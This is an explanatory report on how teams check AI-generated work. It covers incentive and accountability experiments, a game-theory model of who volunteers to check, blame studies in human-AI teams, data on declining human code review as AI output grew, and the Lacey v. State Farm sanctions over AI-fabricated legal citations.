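The largest experiment on this question used money instead of explanations. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers in the United States check figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and marked each value correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the values, but modelled the errors on ones that real language models had made.

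The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the workers could win a bonus for accuracy. Half had to type the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions lasted. They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

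The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to the number of corrections. Workers earned £1.95 for the task, and the most accurate 10% received another 75 pence. If all workers had an equal chance, the bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence each. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. The three wrong answers in a row early in the task might have made reviewers more careful, but they made no meaningful difference either.

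Ability may have mattered more than motivation. Workers caught 82% of errors such as misread digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A bonus gives workers more reason to find errors but does not teach them the rules. Likewise, if the engineer were made accountable for the market section, they would still need to understand the survey to check it.

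A worker who accepted all ten values lost the chance of a 75 pence reward but did not have to explain why to anyone, so this was only a partial test of accountability. The result is a reason to doubt that small rewards for accuracy improve checking, and it does not show whether the same workers would have checked more if someone had asked them to justify their answers.

Having to type a correction had a clearer effect, discouraging workers from disagreeing with the supposed AI. Workers with this requirement marked fewer values as incorrect, so they accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones. The two changes roughly offset each other. Raw accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

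For the launch team, those two kinds of mistake would not offset each other. The analyst would lose only a few minutes looking up a correct figure she had queried, but the team would lose 100 hours if she accepted the 400,000. A measure that counts each as one mistake would leave out most of the harm.

About a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong values and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. As with the pilots, the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so persuading a reviewer to distrust AI would not necessarily make them better at finding errors.

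The typing result is a warning for companies that try to make people answerable by requiring paperwork. If the analyst must write a paragraph to overrule the agent but can accept its figures with one click, only disagreeing takes extra work. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers behave this way when they must document each rejection of an AI recommendation, but their experiment can't answer that. They suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them. The director could also ask for the source behind a few of the figures the analyst accepted, so that accepting a figure takes as much justification as rejecting it.

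## What changes when the whole team is answerable, and can the two forms be combined?

Making the whole team answerable gives every member a reason to want the AI's work checked, but it also lets each member hope a colleague will do it. A team can probably combine shared and individual accountability by making one person answerable for the check and everyone answerable for raising doubts. Tying pay to both individual and team results has a mixed record. Most of this evidence comes from groups that worked without AI. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a review that found a notable gap in research on shared accountability in teams of people and autonomous systems.

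### Waiting for a colleague to check

Suppose the director tells all five members of the launch team that each of them will have to explain any wrong figure in the brief. Every member would now lose the full 20 hours if there were an error. With the same 10% chance of an error and 80% chance of finding it as before, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 hours to each member and takes an hour for the person who does it. Assume for now that all five could do the check equally well, and that a second check would find nothing new.

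Each member then faces these choices, measured in hours saved compared with no check at all:

| | Somebody else checks | Nobody else checks |
|---|---|---|
| Member checks | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Member skips | 1.6 | 0 |

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed games of this kind, in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits everyone. A member does best to check only if nobody else will, so no choice is best in all circumstances. Diekmann linked the outcome in which everyone holds back and everyone loses to the diffusion of responsibility that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968.

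If the members can't talk to one another, each has to guess. Let B be the value of a check to each member, c its cost, n the number of members and q the probability that each one skips. A member who checks saves B − c for certain. A member who skips saves B if at least one of the other n − 1 members checks, which happens with probability 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone uses the same q and nobody can do better by changing. The two choices must then be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better one:

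B − c = B(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/B, so the chance that any one member skips is

q = (c/B)^(1/(n−1))

and the chance that all of them skip is

qⁿ = (c/B)^(n/(n−1))

With c = 1 and B = 1.6, c/B is 0.625. The table's last column assumes that 10 of every 100 briefs contain an error and that checking finds eight of those 10.

| People who could check | Chance that each one skips | Chance that nobody checks | Errors that get through in 100 briefs |
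|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 39% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 79% | 49% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 89% | 56% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 95% | 59% | 6.7 |

One person alone always checks, because 1.6 hours is more than one hour. When a second person could also check, there is some chance that nobody does. That chance rises slightly with each further person, towards a limit of 62.5%.

In this equilibrium each member saves an average of 0.6 hours per brief, the same as they would save by doing the check every time, so they gain nothing from the checks they avoid. Diekmann also noted that payoffs are poor when players randomise like this. *Let George Do It*, another account of the game, points out the irony that a larger group should have an advantage, since one member's effort can serve the whole group regardless of its size.

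Naming one checker solves the problem, as long as everyone knows who it is. If the project lead names the analyst, the analyst saves 0.6 hours per brief and the other four save 1.6 hours each, so the team saves 7 hours instead of 3. In the model, the lead doesn't need to threaten her, because she knows the others will leave the check to her and she would lose by skipping it. But if the engineer believes the lead named the analyst and the analyst believes the lead named the engineer, both will skip the check.

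### When the members split the loss

Naming someone is not enough if the members divide a fixed loss between them. Suppose the whole team loses 20 hours to an error, and two people split the loss equally. A check is now worth 0.8 hours to each of them but still takes an hour, so neither gains by checking, even if they are sure the other won't. The check is still worth doing for the team, because it would save them 1.6 hours together. With five people, each one's share of the loss is 4 hours, and a check is worth only 0.32 hours to each.

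"The team is accountable" can describe either arrangement. Each member bears the full loss when the director makes all five sit through the same unpleasant meeting, but only a fifth of it when the director takes a fixed amount from a shared bonus. In the second case, naming the analyst makes clear whose job the check is but doesn't make it worth her time. The director could change that by adding a personal penalty of more than 8.5 hours for letting an error through, because the analyst's total loss must exceed 12.5 hours before a check with these chances of success is worth an hour. The director could also free up the hour by taking other work off her list.

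### What talking, reputation and goodwill would change

In the model, team members choose once, at the same moment, without talking. A real team can ask "Who's checking the market section?" and decide in a minute. Teams that work together repeatedly can also take turns. If all five members can check, each spends an hour on every fifth brief and saves an average of 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 hours per brief instead of 0.6. If someone skips their turn, the others may stop taking theirs.

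Concern for colleagues also makes a check more likely. If each of the five counts a colleague's hour as worth a quarter of their own, a check is worth 1.6 + 4 × 0.25 × 1.6 = 3.2 hours to each of them, and the chance that nobody checks falls from 56% to 23%. Credit worth half an hour to the person who checks would have the same effect, because it would offset half of the hour that checking takes. Colleagues can give that credit only if they know about the check, so someone has to record it.

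Assuming that a second check finds nothing new may overstate the dilemma somewhat. If members missed errors independently of one another, a second checker would find 80% of the errors that the first one missed, so people would have more reason to check. In the symmetric equilibrium, the probability that nobody checks would then be 28% with two people and 47% with five.

The assumption of equal ability matters more for the launch team. At the engineer's earlier 20% chance of finding an error, a two-hour check would save them only 0.4 hours, so they would never volunteer. The same is probably true of the designer and the lawyer. That would leave the analyst as the only real candidate, and she will check if she realises this. The danger is that she mistakenly counts her four colleagues as possible checkers.

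People who play the game don't follow the equilibrium closely. In the equilibrium, each person volunteers less often when the group is larger or when volunteering costs more. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100 and with two ratios of cost to benefit. A high cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not consistently rise or fall as groups grew. The figures of 39% and 56% therefore illustrate how the incentive works and are not forecasts.

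A small team whose members see one another every day may have less free riding than the model predicts. Wageman and Baker (1997), who studied how rewards and task design affect cooperation, confirmed earlier findings that free riding is weak in small face-to-face groups. Partners in the Berlin monitoring experiments did reduce their effort, but they could not talk to each other. Five people who prepare a launch brief entirely through an AI agent in a chat channel may be more like the Berlin partners than like a group around a table.

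### What shared accountability adds

Under individual accountability, the analyst answers only for the market section and the lawyer only for the legal one, so nobody has to answer for a mismatch between them. An engineer who notices an odd-looking market figure also has no formal reason to mention it. When everyone must explain the whole brief, each member has a reason to watch the others' parts, help a colleague who is short of time and share what they know.

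These contributions often take little time, so even a small share of the loss can be enough to prompt them. Suppose the 400,000 figure looks odd enough that the engineer puts the chance of an error at 30%. Telling the analyst takes five minutes, and she has an 80% chance of finding an error if there is one. The engineer bears a fifth of a 20-hour loss, or 4 hours, so if nobody else would catch the error, the message saves the engineer an expected 0.3 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.96 hours. The same share was far too small to justify an hour's check. Shared accountability may therefore do more to make people speak up than to make them check the survey themselves.

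There is experimental evidence that accountability improves how groups exchange information. *Motivated information processing and group decision-making* (Scholten, van Knippenberg and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment that varied whether groups had to account for how they reached a decision. Groups under this process accountability felt a greater need for information, more often repeated facts that only some members had known, and more often chose the correct option. The researchers traced the better decisions to a stronger wish to understand the problem, which led groups to process the information more systematically. Groups whose members started with different preferences also exchanged more information and decided better.

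Repeating such a fact matters because colleagues may let it pass the first time. After the analyst says that the survey seems to give a smaller number, the conversation may move on to the headline, but the team has a chance to act if someone asks her to go back to it. However, the experiment didn't involve AI, and it varied process accountability rather than whether members were held accountable together or individually. It supports asking the launch team how it reached its figures, but it doesn't show that the team should be held accountable as a whole.

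Accountability can also make groups less influenced by the first information they receive, as it did for individuals in Tetlock's experiments. *The anchoring-bias in groups* reports three studies in which an initial number swayed the judgements of cooperative groups. Holding the groups accountable for their process reduced this bias, as did motivating their members to compete. A launch team that had to explain its method might therefore estimate first-year sales further from the initial figure of 400,000. Competition is a less attractive remedy, because a competing analyst and engineer may withhold useful facts from each other.

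Process accountability has limits too. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) compared it with accountability for results in three studies of individual judgement. Process accountability consistently led to better judgements in relatively simple tasks, where people could weigh each cue separately, but the advantage did not extend to tasks in which the meaning of one cue depended on others. Comparing a figure with its source resembles the simple tasks, while deciding whether a price, a sales forecast and a legal restriction make sense together is more like the complex ones. Much of a cross-functional team's joint work is complex in this way, so asking members to explain their steps may help least with the work for which they most need one another's judgement.

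*Managing Group Decision Making Processes* (Kroon, Hart and van Kreveld, 1991) offers the closest comparison of the two forms in groups. It examined groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree before properly considering the alternatives. Individual accountability reduced groupthink more than collective accountability did, but groups that expected to answer collectively still showed fewer symptoms than control groups. In accountable groups, consensus was harder to reach, influence was more evenly spread, decisions were less risky and members tried harder to affect the outcome.

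Shared accountability in that experiment had a weaker effect than individual accountability but was better than none. The experiment measured how the group behaved, not how many errors it caught, and harder-won agreement takes longer. Still, when influence is spread more evenly in a discussion, the analyst has a better chance of being heard when she disagrees with both the agent and the project lead.

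### Does a mixture work best?

Field evidence gives companies a reason for caution about combining individual accountability, which may make people check, with shared accountability, which may make them talk. Wageman (1995), in *Interdependence and Group Effectiveness*, studied 150 existing teams of service technicians at a large US corporation. Some teams had group tasks, some had individual tasks and others had a hybrid of the two. The company changed its reward system so that teams received group, individual or hybrid rewards. Teams performed best when their tasks and rewards were both purely group or both purely individual, while hybrid arrangements did badly.

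One possible reason is that mixed signals leave people unsure what the company wants. A technician whose bonus depends half on their own repairs and half on the team's has to decide, every time a colleague calls, whether to delay their own work to help. Colleagues may decide differently and resent one another for it.

This seems to conflict with the Berlin experiment on automation, in which pairs did better than one person when each partner expected individual feedback. Three differences may account for the conflict.

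The Berlin partners did a different kind of work. They watched the same system, but neither needed the other's output, so in Wageman's terms their task was close to individual. Read this way, the result is consistent with Wageman, since people did better with individual feedback, which matched the task, than with a team evaluation.

The incentives also differed. Partners learn from feedback how well they did, and giving it to one person takes nothing from the other. Under individual pay, an hour spent helping a colleague can mean an hour of lost earnings. The director could ask the analyst to show her source for the market figure without tying her bonus to how many sections she finishes.

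Finally, Cymek counted cross-checks and the failures people found, whereas Wageman measured how well teams did their jobs. A team under a mixed system could catch more errors and still perform worse overall, because its members help one another less or spend too long on inspection. The technicians' results therefore can't show how mixed rewards would affect the checking of AI output.

Later research is more favourable to combining team and individual rewards. The Incentive Research Foundation's *Academic Research in Action* cites studies in which hybrid rewards, which recognise both the team's results and individual members' behaviour, could produce the best results in small teams with highly interdependent work. The foundation serves the industry that sells incentive programmes, and its summary is weaker evidence than the studies themselves. But the teams it describes are more like the launch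 team than like technicians who mostly make their own repairs.

Wageman and Baker found that task interdependence increased visible cooperation and reward interdependence did not, although reward interdependence was important to performance. Someone who judges these schemes by watching the team can therefore mistake more cooperation for better results. For example, a launch team may seem to be working well because it discusses the brief constantly, even if nobody opens the survey.

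The evidence best fits a combination in which each duty has only one form of accountability, unlike paying everyone half for individual work and half for the team's result. The analyst answers individually for comparing the market figures with the survey, because she can do it alone and the director can trace it to her. All five members answer together for mismatches between sections and for passing on doubts, because no one member can handle these alone. If a fixed 20-hour loss is split five ways, the engineer's 4-hour share is enough reason to send a message. The analyst's share plus a personal penalty of more than 8.5 hours makes the check worth her time. No experiment appears to have tested this arrangement in a team that uses an AI agent.

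### Who people hold responsible when a teammate is an AI system

Team members expect formal accountability after a mistake, but they also have opinions about who deserves the blame, and an AI teammate may change those opinions. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* tested this in four online experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The human member's partner was either an AI system or another person. An audit found that the team had made an error, but participants could not tell which member had caused it.

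Participants rated the human member's responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. Some imagined being that person, and others judged someone else. In the table, d is the difference between the two kinds of team, in standard deviations.

| Study | People | Person judged | Error | With AI partner | With human partner | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
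| 2 | 602 | Another employee | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 602 | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | Loans clients couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 | Another employee | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 601 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The paper also gives the 64.6 as 65.6, but only the lower figure fits the overall effect it reports for that study.

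In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI. The effect was about as large for wrong file numbers, which made another team work some overtime, as for falsified financial information. It also appeared when people judged themselves, although one might expect them to blame the AI.

Participants who judged themselves assigned themselves less than half of the responsibility when their partner was human, but between 48 and 59 points when it was an AI. They may have done so because they had no human colleague to share the blame with, rather than because they were unusually willing to accept it. The sliders also divided responsibility only between the two team members, so participants couldn't assign any to the bank's managers or the company that built the AI system. Someone who thought that software can't be responsible for anything had little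 choice but to move the slider towards the human.

The researchers' explanation is that people see an AI system as less autonomous, meaning less free to act on its own choices. In study 2, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 points by which having an AI partner raised the responsibility assigned to the human. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating to justify their earlier answer. The researchers found no support for two other explanations: that working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, and that people see less of a mind in the AI system. The researchers did not preregister any of the four studies.

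Other research suggests that the effect depends on not knowing who made the mistake. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was human or machine, and blaming one reduced the blame they gave the other. In the bank stories nobody knew who had made the mistake, so people may have fallen back on the assumption that humans are in charge. If the launch team's records showed that the agent misread the survey and that the analyst never opened it, the director would not have to rely on that assumption.

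People can also blame someone who had little chance to prevent the harm. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants held the driver primarily responsible for a crash even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid. Likewise, colleagues might blame a project lead who approved a brief that only the analyst could judge.

None of these findings shows that anyone checks more beforehand. The participants in the bank studies read about an error that had already happened and had no loan applications to examine. The paper acknowledges that it measured what people said about responsibility rather than what they would do. The extra blame could affect checking only if the analyst expected it before she opened the draft and it had harmful consequences for her.

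Even then the effect could be small. Suppose the director's penalty for an undetected error is worth 15 hours and she applies it in proportion to the responsibility she assigns. In the studies where people judged someone else, an AI partner raised the human's share of responsibility by 9 to 13 points. That would add 1.4 to 2 hours to the analyst's expected penalty for an error, which makes a check worth six to ten minutes more to the analyst. The shift in blame also wouldn't settle who checks in a larger team. All four studies had one human and one partner, and if blame moves from the agent to "the humans" as a group, five people can still each wait for someone else to check.

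### How much the person actually contributes

Blame and contribution are separate questions, and one can measure contribution from what people do. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of their decisions that the system's output does not determine. If X is the person's action and Y is the system's output, that share is

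H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X) is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the person's action is, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows what the system recommended. Someone who always follows the system scores 0. Someone whose actions are unrelated to its recommendations scores 1. For example, if an agent approves half of the figures it reviews, and the analyst departs from its verdict 10% of the time in each direction, her score is 0.47.

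A person can have a high score and still be wrong, because the score measures how much she adds to the decision but not whether she adds evidence or noise. An analyst who approved figures by tossing a coin would score 1, since knowing the agent's verdict would not help an observer predict hers.

Douer and Meyer had 60 students act as quality inspectors, deciding from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective while a red or green light showed a classification system's result. The rectangles were hard to tell apart for half of the students and easier for the other half. Everyone worked with both a weaker system, which flagged 69% of defects and 31% of sound items, and a stronger one, which flagged 87% of defects and 13% of sound items. The researchers compared each group's actual contribution with the one that would have produced the best score.

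| Student's ability | System | Best contribution | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Lower | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Higher | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Higher | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

Students who found the rectangles hard to judge relied far too little on the stronger system. Even with its help, they distinguished defective items less well than the system did alone, and they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. This is the opposite of automation bias. It also shows why giving someone a formal role doesn't guarantee that their judgement will improve the result, a point Douer and Meyer make about putting a human "into the loop".

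The students, however, had no better evidence than the same ambiguous rectangle. An analyst who opens the survey is better placed than the weaker inspectors were, because she has information that can show the agent is wrong. Without the survey, a team that insists on her personal judgement may only add her mistakes to the agent's.

The students' ratings of their own contribution closely tracked the model's predictions. They had worked through 200 items and learned after each one whether they were right. The people in the bank studies had never used the imaginary AI system, so their answers may reflect general beliefs about who should take responsibility more than judgments about who contributed what. An analyst who has reviewed 50 of the agent's drafts and learned which figures were wrong should be a better judge of her own contribution than a director who has only heard about the failure.

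*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes judging a person's role in a past failure with separate measures of how much they contributed to the information behind the decision and how reasonable their action was. An analyst who accepted the 400,000 without opening the survey added no information. Whether she acted reasonably depends on what she had reason to believe about the agent, which may have been right in every earlier brief. A director who asks only whether she acted reasonably might never learn that nobody had checked the figure, but asking only about her contribution would leave out whether she had good reason to trust the agent.

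## What happens to checking in working teams that use AI?

Teams can end up checking less of their work when AI lets them produce more than they have time to read. At one software company, the share of code changes that a colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68% while output per developer doubled. Office work leaves fewer records than software development, so the evidence on it comes mostly from surveys and from failures serious enough to reach a court.

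Software development is the best place to start because every step leaves a record. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect and comment on before someone merges it. The record shows who approved a change and when, but not how carefully they read it or why they reviewed it.

### Why developers feel answerable for their code

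For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about what makes them feel accountable for the quality of their code. They identified four personal motives: the engineers' own standards, professional integrity, pride in their code and the wish to protect their reputation. The researchers sent these themes to the interviewees, and the 12 who replied raised no major objections.

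People may describe themselves as more conscientious than they are, so the researchers also ran four focus groups with 23 developers in total. In the first hour, each group reviewed short programs together. In one group, for example, junior developers reviewed senior colleagues' code, and another group reviewed code that several teams depended on. In the second hour, the groups discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of the participants had submitted.

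During the peer reviews, the researchers saw accountability move from the individual to the group. A developer answers alone for code while writing it, but colleagues who review it start to treat its quality as a shared responsibility. ChatGPT's reviews disrupted this shift. Participants doubted its reliability, and the paper concludes that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM" (a large language model). Reputation is probably the most fragile of the four motives because it needs an audience whose opinion matters, whereas a developer's own standards could survive a change of reviewer.

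Simulated reviews can show how people talk about accountability when they have a reviewer's comments in front of them, but they are poor evidence of how carefully people check at work. The participants were freelancers who did not have to maintain the code afterwards, and the researchers did not compare how many defects people caught in the two kinds of review. The ChatGPT review also always came second and covered different code, so tiredness or the change of code could explain some of the contrast.

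### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the result using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

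Among developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early 2025 level by April 2026. AI does not account for all of the rise. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

| | Earlier | Later |
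|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that received a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that did not rose from about 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

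These records do not prove that reviewers became careless, because a reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. Company policy also caused some of the decline, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The logs are consistent both with reviewers relaxing because an AI tool had already checked a change and with reviewers running out of time.

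The decline extended beyond the AI's work. After the researchers adjusted for size, changes that the company labelled as AI-authored were as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same person in the same month. The AI-labelled changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. When AI adds many changes to a review queue, colleagues may therefore have less time to review human-written work too.

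The company coped with the surge by merging more changes without a written human comment. As a result, delays across all merged changes had eased by 2026. Among changes that did receive a comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and still about 73 hours in 2026.

### Why a steady revert rate does not prove that checking held up

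A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. If weaker review had let many more defects through, reverts might have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not claim that it rules out hidden harms.

The revert rate can stay the same while more defects remain in the program, because people can revert a defective change only after someone notices the defect. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious defect and people notice half of these in time. They revert 2% of changes, and another 2% remain in the program with a defect. If the defect rate doubles to 8% but people now notice only a quarter, they still revert 2% of changes, but 6% remain with a defect.

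When the volume of work grows, a falling share of reverts can hide a rise in their number. The researchers estimate that by April 2026 AI use had increased each developer's reverts by a factor of 1.4 and their total pull requests by a factor of 1.8. The measure is also indirect, because it counts how many pull requests were reverts rather than tracking whether each AI-written change was later undone.

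Developers also often repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. In the week after submitting an AI-labelled change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These developers seem to have been busier in general, with little sign of extra repair work.

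The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because reviewers decide whether a change is merged. If they become more lenient, poor changes are merged as easily as good ones. Neither measure captures code that works today but will be hard to maintain in two years. Judging the launch team's brief by the fact that nobody withdrew it in the first week would be a similar mistake, since the harm from the 400,000 figure would come when the customers failed to appear.

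### Reviewing changes from coding agents

In public software projects, most changes written by AI agents have no human review on record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests in popular projects. Its counts give this breakdown:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12% |
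| People only | 1,316 | 4% |

A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, so the 84% in the first two rows is an upper limit on the share that nobody checked. The figure also depends on the method. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) also analysed 33,596 pull requests from the same dataset and found that 7,408 (22%) had received feedback from reviewers, compared with the 16% that had human participation in the first analysis.

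Agents' changes merge faster on average than people's, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), but changes from four of the five agents studied draw more comments. The speed may reflect easier work, such as updates to documentation. That would help explain why the result was different at the company, where AI-labelled changes took longer to review than other changes of similar size by the same author. The extra comments may not reflect closer human attention, because a count that includes automated reviewers can rise with no extra human effort. At the company, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

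The number of times a change goes back to its author is a better sign of effort, but the findings conflict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company, the number of rounds was about the same for both. More rounds could mean that reviewers caught more mistakes, or that the code contained more of them. Telling these apart requires knowing how many defects each change contained, which none of these measures shows.

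*On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at how much of a project's code each contributor "owned", a measure of their stake in it. Changes from contributors who owned little or no code took longer to merge when they worked without AI, but when they worked with AI, their changes merged faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. These contributors may have been doing simpler tasks. If the tasks were equally difficult, though, the people who knew the project least, and were least able to judge the AI's code, were also getting the least help from colleagues.

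The broadest count suggests that a small number of prolific people account for much of the unreviewed work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI throughout, and the rate for changes with such a trace was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

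A hypothetical project shows how weighting can have this effect. Nine people each submit 10 AI-written changes, and colleagues review 80% of them. A tenth person submits 100, and colleagues review 30%. The average contributor's review rate is 75%, but colleagues review only 54% of all the changes. A manager who asked the team would hear, correctly, that nearly everyone's work usually gets reviewed, but more than half of the AI-written changes come from the one person whose work usually isn't reviewed.

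Some projects have responded with policies that generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and remain accountable (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026). Projects with such policies have more disclosure and longer review discussions, but this may be because projects that already care about review are more likely to write a policy.

### When the recipient does the checking

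In an office, a poor AI draft may reach the person who needs it without any formal review. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, published in Harvard Business Review, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that it made up about 15% of the work they received, and that each instance took almost two hours to deal with.

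BetterUp sells coaching and training to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The estimates also depend on recipients' memories and their guesses about which documents came from AI. A respondent could easily count a badly written report from a disliked colleague as AI output. The survey didn't measure the time lost to poor work that people had written themselves, so it can't show how much of the two hours AI added.

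The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The larger figure assumes that 41% of employees are affected (4,100 × $186 × 12 is about $9.2 million). It does not subtract the time senders saved, so it is an estimate of recipients' losses, not of AI's net effect on the company.

The mechanism is plausible even if the estimates are too high. Suppose the designer on the launch team has the agent write a market summary, which takes five minutes instead of an hour, and sends it to the analyst without reading it. The analyst then spends two hours finding out where the numbers came from. The designer saves 55 minutes, the analyst loses two hours, and the team loses 65 minutes overall. In the earlier rule for when a member checks, the sender's own loss L is small because someone else fixes the errors. If the analyst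 corrects the summary without saying so, the designer may never learn that there was a problem.

Software records provide a similar but independent measurement. The finding that AI-labelled changes spent 20% longer in human review is based on timestamps rather than people's memories, and the researchers did not work for the company. But elapsed time is not the same as hours worked, because a change can wait in a queue for a day while its reviewer does other things. A better office study would time recipients as they correct AI and human drafts of the same document, without telling them which is which.

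### A brief that passed between two law firms

Court records can show who handled an AI contribution and what they later said they had assumed. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, the two law firms representing the plaintiff submitted a ten-page brief. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The Central District of California's sanctions order (2025) and the lawyers' sworn statements describe how this happened.

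Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief, and on April 9 he emailed it to a partner and an associate at the other firm, K&L Gates. He did not tell them he had used AI, and they did not ask. The associate turned the outline into a draft and sent it back on April 11. Over the weekend, Copeland and the K&L Gates partner, Ryan Keech, commented on the draft, and the associate revised it with Copeland and one of his colleagues. Copeland then said his firm would finalise and file the brief, which it did on April 14.

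The text crossed between the firms several times, and each of the four lawyers who worked on it had a chance to look up the citations. The court had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle part of the case, and as far as he could establish, nobody looked them up. The citations supported the argument that everyone wanted to make, so they conflicted with nothing in the draft, and the back-and-forth that is supposed to expose errors did not expose these.

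Keech said he did not doubt the citations because he had worked with Copeland for years and respected his firm. He also "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that the final steps would include a citation check. Copeland accepted responsibility for not telling his colleagues about the AI, not checking the citations or asking anyone else to, and not properly supervising the process. He had already read the state bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to verify sources. These accounts come from people facing sanctions, who look better if they trusted too much than if they did not care, but Wilner saw no reason to disbelieve them.

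Wilner had tried to read the cited cases and emailed the lawyers at about 4 pm on the day of filing to say that he could not verify two of them. A new version arrived about two hours later with those two citations corrected but about half a dozen other AI errors still in place. Keech said he was confident at that point that there were no problems beyond those Wilner had identified. The flagged citations seem to have had the same effect as a first inspector's marks, drawing attention to the known errors and away from the rest. Wilner suggested that resubmitting the brief without disclosing the AI use was perhaps the most egregious part of the episode.

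He called it a "collective debacle," struck the briefs, refused the plaintiff's request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with each liable for the whole sum. He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, partly because their apologies were sincere. The client, who had done nothing wrong, did not have to pay but lost the chance to obtain the documents.

### A supervisor's citations that nobody checked

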